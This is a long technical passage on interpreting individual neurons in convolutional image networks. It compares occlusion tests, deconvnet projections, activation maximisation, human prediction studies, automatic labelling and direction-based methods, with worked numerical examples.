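Covering part of the image should lower the activation if the projection is strong there, but not if it is blank. Measuring the drop takes only forward passes, so the result doesn't depend on the switches or the backward rectifier. A cover entirely outside the receptive field must leave the activation unchanged, so placing one there is a quick check that the code is recording the right neuron.

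### Covering the five pixels

The earlier example had the image (1, 2, 0, 3, 4) and a neuron with an activation of 4. We can cover one pixel at a time, first with 2, the image's average brightness, and then with 0:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Activation with the pixel set to 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Activation with the pixel set to 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
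| Deconvnet projection | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Covering the third pixel with grey changes the neuron's activation most. It removes the fall in brightness before that pixel and two thirds of the rise after it, and the activation drops to zero. The projection is strong at this pixel, as it should be. But it is blank at the fourth pixel, where the cover lowers the activation to 3, and at the first, where the cover raises the activation to 5 by removing an inhibitory signal.

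The other two results are artefacts. The second pixel already has a brightness of 2, so a grey cover doesn't change it and can't test whether the neuron depends on it. At the fifth pixel, the activation rises because the cover creates a fall in brightness from 3 to 2 that the image did not contain, and the neuron has a positive weight for falls in that region.

The black cover is more misleading. The third pixel, the most important in the image, is already black, so covering it seems to have no effect. Covering the fifth pixel creates a steep fall in brightness and nearly doubles the activation. The colour of the cover can therefore determine which pixels look important.

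### Choosing the cover

On a photograph, a grey square adds four straight edges and four corners. That is a serious problem for a second-layer neuron, which may well respond to corners. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* warns that filling a region with one uniform value can produce changes in the prediction that make no sense (2022). There are three common ways to soften the problem:

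- **Fade the cover out.** *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) blends each pixel towards the local average, fully at the centre of the cover and less and less further out, so there is no sharp border.
- **Use random values.** This avoids a uniform surface but adds a fine texture of its own.
- **Fill the gap with plausible content.** Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, drew ten replacements for each region from a normal distribution that took the surrounding pixels into account, and averaged the results.

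Filling the covered region with plausible content changes what the test measures, because the region then counts as important only if the neuron depends on it and its content can't be predicted from its surroundings. This method is also slow. Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 minutes for one photograph with AlexNet and 70 minutes with VGG. For most purposes, we suggest covering the region in two different ways and trusting only the drops in activation that appear with both.

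The size of the cover is a compromise. Zintgraf and colleagues found that replacing a single pixel measurably affected the output, but the signs of these small effects were hard to interpret. Windows ten pixels wide gave smoother maps that were still sharp, while very large windows gave blurred ones. The right size also depends on the layer. A square 11 pixels wide hides 17% of the receptive field of a second-layer neuron in Zeiler and Fergus's network, but only 0.6% of a fifth-layer neuron's.

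In practice, a deep neuron depends on much less than its full field. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured this by covering photographs with random 11 × 11 patches, three pixels apart, which meant about 5,000 altered copies of each photograph. They recorded the change in one unit's activation for each copy, centred the resulting maps on the unit's position and averaged them over the photographs that excited it most. For a network trained to recognise scenes, the widths were:

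| Layer | Theoretical field (pixels) | Measured field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling 1 | 19 | 18 |
| Pooling 2 | 67 | 37 |
| Convolution 3 | 99 | 52 |
| Convolution 4 | 131 | 60 |
| Pooling 5 | 195 | 72 |

In the last row, the measured field covers only about a seventh of the theoretical field's area, which is consistent with the bell-shaped influence that Luo and colleagues found. A fifth-layer projection that fills the whole theoretical field with contours would therefore fail the covering test over most of that area.

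Halving the step between positions of the covering square quadruples the number of forward passes. For a fifth-layer neuron in Zeiler and Fergus's network, the square only has to move across a receptive field 139 pixels wide. An 11-pixel square moved three pixels at a time therefore needs 43 × 43 = 1,849 passes.

The test should record the activation of a single neuron at its fixed position, because a projection belongs to one neuron. The sum over a feature map can behave differently. If the chosen neuron has an activation of 50 and the rest of its feature map adds up to 200, silencing the neuron completely lowers the sum by only 20%. Covering something at the other end of the photograph can also lower the sum without affecting the neuron. Zintgraf and colleagues made a separate map of the drops for each unit in a feature map and averaged these maps, but because the drops add up, this gives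 the same result as recording the feature map's mean activation.

Covering can also miss parts that matter. If either of a dog's eyes is enough to excite a neuron, covering one of them changes little. The reverse test, keeping one eye and blurring everything else, would show that one eye is enough. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) search for the region of a given area that preserves the most activation, and then for the smallest area that preserves enough of it. They allow only smooth regions, because an unrestricted search tends to find odd patterns that exploit the network's weaknesses. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher class score than the whole photograph. The method can also use a single neuron's activation instead of a class score, so the region it finds could be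 compared directly with a projection.

### The three photographs of 2013

Zeiler and Fergus tested whether their network recognised objects or only their surroundings by sliding a grey square over three photographs. At each position they recorded the probability of the correct class and the summed activity of one fifth-layer feature map, the one that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. They printed the feature map's projection alongside the results. The paper doesn't give the size of the square or how far it moved each time.

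| Photograph | Strongest feature map responded to | Class probability depended most on |
|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian with a ball | the dog's face | the dog's face |
| Car with lettering on it | the lettering | the wheel |
| Several objects, including a dog | faces | the dog |

In the first photograph, covering the dog's face lowered both the feature map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". When the face was covered but the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead.

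In the car photograph, the lettering produced the strongest response in the layer, but the network's answer depended mainly on the wheel. The projection of the strongest feature map would therefore have been a wrong explanation of the classification. Zeiler and Fergus explain the similar result for the third photograph by noting that the classifier uses many feature maps at once.

In all three photographs, the feature map's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the projection. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the projection corresponds to the image structure that stimulates the feature map, "hence validating the other visualizations" in the paper.

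Three photographs are too few to support that conclusion. The experiment covered only the most active layer 5 feature map in each photograph, so it provides no evidence about layers 2 to 4. The match between the projection of one neuron and the summed activity of a whole map is also loose, and it was judged by eye.

A more basic problem is that a wrong projection would probably also have passed. Mahendran and Vedaldi's swap test found that different neurons at the same position in a deep layer give nearly the same picture. If so, the projection of a feature map unrelated to faces would also have overlapped the dog's face, and the activity would have dropped in the same place. Even a plain crop of the photograph, centred on the strongest neuron, would have passed. The experiment does support the claim that the projection was in roughly the right place in these three cases.

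### Where a pattern is and what it is

Covering part of an image removes its outline, colour, texture and shading together. If the activation falls, we know that something there mattered, but not which of these it was. We can't tell from the drop map whether the neuron responds specifically to the eye shown in the projection or would respond to any dark spot.

The drop map is better evidence of location than the projection because we know exactly what it measures. The deconvnet takes less computation, since it needs one backward pass instead of a couple of thousand forward passes. The projection is also supposed to show details, which the covering test can't check.

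To test the details, we have to alter the pattern without removing it. Each change should remove one property that the projection suggests and keep the others. If the projection of a supposed dog-face neuron shows eyes and a nose, we can replace them in the image with three plain dark discs. If the activation doesn't drop, the neuron responds to the arrangement of spots, and the lifelike eyes in the projection came from the photograph. For the car, we could turn the lettering upside down or replace it with stripes of similar width and contrast.

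Making the same change in several photographs is more informative still. Zeiler and Fergus did something like this with five photographs of dogs, although not for a single neuron. They covered the same part of each dog's face, noted which of a layer's features went up and which went down, and measured how far the five patterns of change disagreed:

| Covered part | Disagreement in layer 5 | Disagreement in layer 7 |
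|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Left eye | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| Nose | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| Random places | 0.107 | 0.073 |

In layer 5, covering an eye had a more consistent effect across the dogs than covering a random patch. This is modest evidence, obtained without a projection, that the layer represents eyes as such. In layer 7, the difference almost disappeared.

### Scoring the maps against outlined objects

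Larger tests of the deconvnet start from class scores. Mahendran and Vedaldi used 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the main object. They projected the network's highest class score back to the image and kept the largest absolute value among the three colour channels at each pixel. They then gave the result to GrabCut, a program that turns a rough guess at an object's location into a clean outline. As a baseline, they gave GrabCut the same blurry central blob for every photograph.

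They scored the outlines in two ways. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area the two outlines share by the total area they cover together. Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels the program correctly assigns to object or background.

| Map given to GrabCut | IoU, AlexNet | IoU, VGG-16 | Pixel accuracy, AlexNet | Pixel accuracy, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.1% | 56.3% | 82.8% | 82.5% |
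| Guided backpropagation | 55.6% | 56.3% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Deconvnet | 48.3% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| Central blob | 46.3% | 46.3% | 79.0% | 79.0% |

Overall, the deconvnet located the object about as well as the blob, which ignores the photograph. It scored two points higher than the blob on IoU and about three points lower on pixel accuracy. The two measures can rank methods differently when one method marks too large an area. Suppose an object fills 20 of an image's 100 pixels. An outline that marks 10 of those 20 and nothing else has an IoU of 50% and an accuracy of 90%. One that marks all 20 plus 16 others has a higher IoU, 56%, but a lower accuracy, 84%.

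GrabCut may explain some of this, since Mahendran and Vedaldi suspected that it favors diffuse maps over sharp ones. Guided backpropagation's much crisper pictures did no better than the gradient's fuzzy ones. But GrabCut alone can't explain why the deconvnet did so much worse than guided backpropagation, since both give sharp edges.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) used a "pointing game" instead of outlines in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. A map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the chosen class. On the harder photographs in the PASCAL VOC dataset, which contain a small target and at least one other kind of object, always pointing at the centre scored a hit 42.6% of the time. An improved version of the deconvnet scored between 45.9% and 52.8% across three networks, and the gradient between 56.8% and 61.4%.

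One of their results is more favourable to the method. When they subtracted the map for "not this class" from the map for the class, the deconvnet's pointing game score on one network rose from 49.4% to 67.7%. Its maps therefore contain information about the class, but an outline shared by all classes obscures it. This is consistent with the tiny differences that Sixt and colleagues measured for a related method, because the pointing game uses only the position of a map's highest point, and even a very faint difference can peak in the right place.

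A network may legitimately use the background of a photograph, so Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. The network answers a question, such as what colour a particular object is, and the question determines which objects are relevant. Arras and colleagues measured how much of each map's total value lay on those objects. They tested ten methods, and some of the results contradicted earlier comparisons. The test doesn't alter the images, so artefacts from covering part of an image can't affect the scores.

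### Removing pixels in order of importance

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* takes a different approach, which needs no outlines. If a map ranks the regions of a photograph correctly, destroying them in that order should make the class score collapse quickly. The paper measures the collapse by the average drop over the first $L$ steps,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle,$$

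where $f$ is the class score, $x^{(k)}$ is the photograph after $k$ removals and the angle brackets denote the average over all photographs. If the score goes from 10 to 7 to 5, the result for two steps is (0 + 3 + 5)/3 ≈ 2.7. If it goes from 10 to 9 to 5, the result is 2, because the map put the less important region first.

The experiment used 5,040 photographs from each of three datasets, ImageNet, SUN397 and MIT Places. It divided each photograph into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares, 15.7% of the image, with random values, repeating each run ten times.

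Relevance propagation came first on all three datasets. The deconvnet came second and clearly beat a random order. Gradient maps came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than random. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no AOPC values. Its only table of numbers compares the file sizes of the maps as a measure of how noisy they are. On ImageNet, the average compressed PNG was 154 KB for relevance propagation, 164 KB for the deconvnet and 177 KB for the gradient. A small file doesn't show that a map is accurate, since a blank map would have an even smaller one.

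The deconvnet does better than the gradient here, but worse in the segmentation test and most of the pointing game. One reason is that a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a square with noise is a large change. We also suspect that the random order was too easy a baseline. Objects usually have more edges than the sky or wall behind them, so an ordinary edge detector would probably beat a random order too. The deconvnet's pictures strongly emphasise edges, so without an edge detector in the comparison, we can't tell how much of the deconvnet's success came from the network.

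Later research gives more reasons to be careful with such rankings. A photograph full of noisy squares is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the score may fall just because the image is strange. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the ranking of methods depends strongly on what replaces the removed pixels. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that deleting, blurring or averaging pixels often fails to separate genuine maps from randomly generated ones. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that such scores poorly predict whether a map helps people.

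Recent tests tend to leave out the deconvnet. For example, *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites it among earlier methods, but the paper's ImageNet comparison includes the plain gradient and several newer methods instead.

### Running the removal test on one neuron

All these large tests concern class outputs, and their results may not hold for single neurons. Class scores are the deconvnet's worst case, so the tests may be too harsh on it. An outlined object is also the wrong target for most neurons. The map for a neuron that responds to eyes should not highlight the whole dog, and the map for a neuron that responds to grass should not highlight the dog at all.

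The removal test adapts easily, because it needs no outlines. We replace the class score with the neuron's activation and remove squares only inside its receptive field, which for a fifth-layer neuron in Zeiler and Fergus's network has room for 15 × 15 squares of 9 × 9 pixels. We then remove them in the order given by the projection and compare the fall in activation with the fall for four other orders:

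- a random order
- squares nearest the centre of the field first
- squares with the strongest edges first, according to a simple edge detector
- the order given by another neuron's projection, at the same position and with the same switches

Beating the random order is weak evidence, since the centre of the receptive field matters more for almost any neuron. The last comparison is the important one because if another neuron's projection silences our neuron just as quickly, the picture may well mark the right region, but we could have got the same information from any of the neuron's neighbours.

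## Other ways to find out what a neuron responds to

People who inspect a neuron usually want to know what kind of image activates it, which part of a photograph affects its activation, or how to label it. A deconvnet projection is more useful for some of these questions than for others. The simplest of the several other tools needs no backward pass.

### The strongest images without a projection

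Before using the deconvnet, we search a dataset for the image patches that activate a feature map most strongly, and we can simply display those patches. The search requires a large set of images and one forward pass per image, but a single run covers every feature map in the network. However, we can't tell from a patch alone whether the feature map responds to a pattern or to the pattern's usual surroundings, and the top nine images leave out weaker activations.

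*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) covers the weaker activations more systematically than printing a few extra blocks would. It divides the range from zero to the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and picks random images from each. If the highest activation is 50, the lowest interval runs from 0 to 5 and probably contains most of the dataset, while the highest may contain only a handful of images. We would print the number of images beside each interval to show how common each level of response is.

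### Images optimised to excite the neuron

Activation maximisation, which Erhan and colleagues proposed in 2009, needs no dataset. It starts from random values and repeatedly moves the image $x$ in the direction that raises the neuron's activation $f$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x},$$

where η is the step size. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use 1,000 steps for every picture. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, which cost roughly the same when only the image changes, so 25 pictures take about as much computing as a search through 50,000 photographs. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts lower cost among the advantages of optimisation. That is true for a few units, but the search is cheaper for a whole layer.

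Without further restrictions, the result is usually fine noise that excites the neuron strongly but doesn't look like anything recognizable. Zhu and Cangelosi therefore adjust the image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels, and apply random transformations such as shifts and rotations at each step to eliminate fragile patterns. Such restrictions make the pictures readable, but they also partly determine what the pictures show.

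In the five-pixel example, if each pixel must stay between 0 and 4, exactly two images, (4, 4, 0, 4, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 4, 0), give the neuron its highest possible activation, 12. Both contain a fall in brightness on the left and a rise followed by a fall on the right, which together cover everything that excites this neuron. The projection (0, 4, −4, 0, 0) showed only the fall on the left.

The second neuron from the swap test has the same two best images as the first, even though a rise at the left edge inhibits it three times as strongly. An optimised image leaves out whatever inhibits the neuron, so it can't show how strong the inhibition is. We can find this out by searching for the image that gives the neuron its lowest value before the rectifier. Both neurons reach their minimum for images such as (0, 4, 4, 4, 4), but the minimum is −4 for the first neuron and −12 for the second.

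A related method, *Feature Accentuation* (2024), starts from a chosen photograph instead of noise. It raises the neuron's activation while penalising changes in an earlier layer, so the result stays close to the photograph.

### Optimised images that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose optimised images have nothing to do with their normal behaviour. One construction combines a unit F that responds to feathers with a unit D that responds to donuts. A small added classifier E outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image that someone is optimising. In symbols, with a large constant $k$,

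$$B = \max(D - kE,\,0), \qquad C = \max(F - k(1-E),\,0), \qquad A = B + C.$$

For a photograph, B is zero and the new unit A equals F, so A responds to feathers in every photograph. During optimisation, C is zero and A equals D, so optimising an image for A produces a donut. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer of Inception V1 a circuit of this kind, and the network's top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

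A second construction adds a unit with a very low bias and needs no classifier. Optimised images usually excite a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the added unit can stay inactive on photographs and dominate at higher activations. With this construction, all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produced nearly the same picture, while the validation accuracy didn't change.

Both constructions require someone to tamper with the network. Geirhos and colleagues also found that unaltered networks process optimised images largely along different paths from natural ones, which matters more for ordinary use. They conclude that optimised images do not explain how a network processes natural images. Our conclusion is weaker. An optimised image shows something that *can* excite the neuron, and we then have to check whether the same pattern appears in the photographs that excite it.

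We think this kind of trick would also work on the deconvnet, even though it starts from a real photograph. For a photograph of feathers, B outputs zero, but the deconvnet does not apply the rectifier masks and sends equal signals back to D and F. Its picture would mix a donut into the feathers, whereas in a gradient map the signal would stop at B.

### What people can predict from the pictures

A picture of what a neuron responds to should help people predict its response to a new image. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Inception V1. Participants saw reference images for a feature map, either optimised or natural, and then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. There were 10 participants in the first experiment and 23 in the second.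 Guessing would give the right answer 50% of the time.

| Reference images | Natural | Optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest, second experiment | 73% | about 65% |

Participants scored higher with natural images than with optimised images in every comparison. In the first experiment, they also answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images. Experts did no better than lay people, and feature maps that looked especially interpretable gave only slightly higher scores than random ones. The size of the natural images' advantage is less certain, because the score for optimised images differed by ten points between the two experiments.

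The test images were natural, which could give natural references an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how units behave on natural images, which seems right to us. We are more cautious about the scores because each pair contained one photograph from near the top of the feature map's range and one from near the bottom. People would probably score lower on less extreme pairs.

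Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a feature map and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covering a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. The study had 323 online participants and two experts, with 50 online participants in each of the main experiment's five conditions.

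Without any reference images, people were right 60% of the time. This rose to 67% with optimised images and to between 66% and 67% with natural and mixed references. Two simple rules came close, each scoring 63%: always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered, and always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied region. The two experts, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants.

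Together, the two studies suggest that reference images help people recognize what sort of photograph excites a feature map, but are much less helpful for identifying which part of the photograph is responsible. Deconvnet projections should show that part, but neither study tested them.

The closest condition used natural images with everything blurred except the most important patch, which was found by covering parts of the image. This method marks the right region more reliably than a projection does, but accuracy stayed in the same range as with unmarked photographs. The margins of error are several points wide, so a small benefit is possible, but given this result we doubt that a deconvnet picture would help much just by marking a location.

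Each participant saw only one kind of reference image, so other researchers can add a deconvnet condition without repeating the rest. We would compare a group that sees patches alone, a group that sees patches with their projections, and a group that sees patches with projections of a different neuron from the same position. If the last two groups scored the same, people would have learned nothing about the neuron from its projections. The test would have to use single neurons, because Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the activations over each feature map.

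*VITAL* (2025) introduces another optimisation method. In part of its 58-person study, participants rated how well pictures from this and competing methods reflected the images that activate a neuron most strongly. The new method did well, but a picture can resemble those images without helping anyone predict the neuron's activation.

### Networks trained to invert a layer

The inversion networks of Dosovitskiy and Brox reconstruct an image from all the activations of a layer, so they show what the whole layer preserves, not what one neuron detects. Because they don't use the switches, everything in the reconstructed image comes from the activations and from what the inversion network learned about photographs.

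Each layer needs its own inversion network, trained for 15 to 60 passes through the training images. After that, one reconstruction takes about 5 milliseconds. Blur in a reconstruction shows which details the activations do not determine. In AlexNet, even the class scores were enough to recover an image's colours and the rough positions of large objects, so the network's layers discard less information than one might expect.

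The main danger is that the reconstruction network fills in details that the features don't contain. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained networks to reconstruct colour photographs from features of greyscale ones, the networks often coloured grass and sky correctly, but sometimes used the wrong colour. The picture alone doesn't show which details came from the features and which the network filled in.

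We could adapt the method to a single neuron by reconstructing the image with and without the neuron's activation and subtracting the results. However, the inversion network would not have been trained on layers with one activation missing, so we would treat the difference as at most a hint about what the neuron responds to.

### Descriptions in words

Automatic methods can also give a neuron a label such as "cat". Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, put many of these methods into one formula. A concept $c$ is a function that gives the probability that it appears in an image, and the label is the concept whose values best match the neuron's activations $f$ on a set of images:

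$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c\,\in\,C}\; \mathrm{sim}(f, c).$$

Network Dissection gets its concept values from images that people have annotated, while CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on both images and text. Once the concept values are available, labelling a whole layer takes little compute. However, the method can only choose labels from the list $C$. If a neuron responds to two dark spots above a third and the list contains "dog" but nothing about spots, the method labels the neuron "dog".

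Yan and colleagues asked when such a label would hold up on other images from the same source. If the measure of similarity is accuracy, the share of images on which neuron and concept agree, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every measured score lies within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value, where $n$ is the number of images. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, this gives about 0.023. The chosen concept's true score is then at most 0.046 below that of the best concept on the list.

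Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to an image with the concept than to one without it. Rare concepts are harder to score reliably. For a concept that appears in one image in a thousand, the same calculation gives a margin of about 0.73, which makes a score between 0 and 1 nearly useless.

Accuracy converges fastest, but it can give a poor match a high score. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a neuron is active on 5% of images and a concept appears in 0.1% of them. The two agree on 95.08% of the images, but a concept that never appears would agree on 95%, because the neuron is usually inactive. Intersection over union reflects the poor match much better, with a score of only 0.018.

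Yan and colleagues also check whether a neuron keeps the same label when the images change. They repeatedly resample the dataset, label the neuron each time, and report a set of candidate concepts that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. A set containing both "snow" and "dog" would show uncertainty that either word alone would hide.

Neither guarantee establishes what causes the neuron to activate. Yan and colleagues warn about a neuron in a chest X-ray model that supposedly detects lung opacity but responds to a hospital's markings. If the markings and the opacity appear together throughout the dataset, the explanation "lung opacity" could score highly and hold up in every resampling. To find the mistake, someone would have to remove the markings from an image and measure the activation again.

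### A softer backward pass

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, return to the idea of carrying a signal back to the pixels, but with new rules. For a given image, they treat the network as a matrix $W(x)$ that depends on which units are active. Its transpose carries a chosen output back to the image, and they call the result a pullback. With ordinary rectifiers and max pooling, this is identical to the gradient, so they soften both steps on the way back:

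$$r \;\rightarrow\; r\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{\tau}\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

At a rectifier, $r$ is the returning signal, $a$ is the forward input, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below the given value. With their setting of τ = 0.6, a unit with an input of −0.3 passes on 31% of the signal, and one with an input of −3 passes on almost nothing. At a pooling region, each position receives a share $p_i$ of the signal according to its activation $z_i$, with τ = 0.3, instead of the maximum receiving the whole signal.

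Like the deconvnet, the soft pullback lets some signal through inactive units. The difference is that it decides how much by the unit's forward input, not by the sign of the returning signal, and it keeps negative signals. The five-pixel image gives these results for the two neurons of the swap test:

| Rule | Weights (−1, 1) on map B | Weights (−3, 1) on map B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0, −2, 1, 0) | (3, −2, −2, 1, 0) |
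| Soft pullback | (0.92, 0.08, −2.00, 1.02, −0.02) | (2.76, −1.76, −2.00, 1.02, −0.02) |
| Deconvnet | (0, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, −1, 0, 0) |

Here the soft pullback is a slightly smoothed gradient, and it distinguishes the neurons. It also splits the signal equally between tied positions, so the result no longer depends on how the software breaks ties. For GELU, where the deconvnet has no agreed rule, the pullback multiplies the signal by Φ(a). A signal of −4 at an input of −1 keeps its sign and becomes −0.63.

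Satkiewicz and colleagues compared four gradient-based methods with their pullback versions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using three networks and five measures. The pullback version did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and worse in 7, and the other 7 were undecided. The largest gains were in infidelity, the squared error in using a map to predict how a perturbation will change the class score. In ResNet-50, infidelity was 83.3 for the gradient and 6.0 for the soft pullback.

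A sixth measure, which correlates the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, much as a swap test would, gave less encouraging results. In ResNet-50, the average correlation was close to zero for both the gradient (0.03) and the soft pullback (0.06), but the standard deviation was 0.23 for the gradient and 0.42 for the soft pullback. For a typical photograph, the soft pullback's two maps were therefore more strongly correlated, either positively or negatively. When the method changed the photograph over five successive steps, the average correlation was 0.21, compared with 0.002 when the same procedure used gradients. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that classes share visual features, which may explain some of the correlation.

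These tests used only class scores, and the comparison did not include the deconvnet. Satkiewicz and colleagues leave hidden neurons to future work. The rule is easy to apply to a hidden neuron, but anyone who does so should run the swap test first.

### When one neuron responds to several patterns

All the tools so far are based on the assumption that a neuron responds to one definite thing. The feature map that responded to snow at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones is a problem for this assumption. Borowski and colleagues call a unit polysemantic if several different concepts excite it strongly. No single picture can describe such a unit, and an average of several pictures would describe it even worse.

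Zhu and Cangelosi describe a 2016 method by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune that produces a separate optimised image for each type of pattern that activates a neuron. This works well if the patterns are views of one object, but if they are unrelated, we still can't tell from the neuron's activation which one is present.

A more radical approach is to interpret directions in a layer's activation space instead of single neurons. Suppose snow adds (3, 1) to the activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ of two neurons, and a dog adds (1, 3). Both neurons respond to both things, but the weighted sum $\tfrac38 h_1 - \tfrac18 h_2$ gives 1 for snow and 0 for a dog. Snow therefore corresponds to a direction in the layer rather than to either neuron alone.

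The example contains two different directions for snow. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call (3, 1) the encoding direction and (⅜, −⅛) the decoding direction. We use the decoding direction to find where in an image the concept is present. To test whether the network uses the concept, we move the activations along the encoding direction and measure how the prediction changes. Doumanoglou and colleagues learn such pairs without labels by clustering a layer's activations, taking into account how the rest of the network uses them.

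A backward pass can start from a decoding direction as easily as from a neuron, but the deconvnet handles this badly because its first rectifier deletes the negative weight, −⅛. This leaves the ordinary projection of the first neuron, including both the snow and the dogs. The gradient keeps the negative weight.

Sparse autoencoders are another way to find directions. They learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. The 2010 deconvolutional network had a similar aim, but it rebuilt pixels instead of activations. We still need to interpret the features, using the same tools we use for neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* relies mainly on dataset images and optimised images for this.

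People can often predict a single neuron's responses far better than chance, which *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) takes as a sign that studying single neurons is not entirely misguided. The paper also notes that networks may store features across many units. It found that larger models and larger datasets did not make individual units easier to interpret.

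### Matching the tool to the question

| Question | Tool to start with | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| What kinds of photograph excite this neuron? | Dataset images from the whole range of activations | New photographs that separate patterns which usually occur together |
| What else could excite it? | Optimised images from several starting points | Whether the pattern appears in strongly activating photographs |
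| Which part of this photograph matters? | Occlusion | Whether a second kind of cover gives the same answer |
| How does the activation respond to tiny changes? | Gradient map | The activation after an actual small change |
| Which simple patterns feed a neuron in the first few layers? | Deconvnet | Projections of other neurons with the same switches |
| What does a whole layer preserve? | Inversion network | Whether details come from the features or from guesswork |
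| What is a short name for this neuron? | Automatic description | Other datasets, and images with the named concept removed |
| Does the neuron mix unrelated patterns? | Dataset images, then directions or sparse autoencoder features | Whether each direction responds to only one of the patterns |
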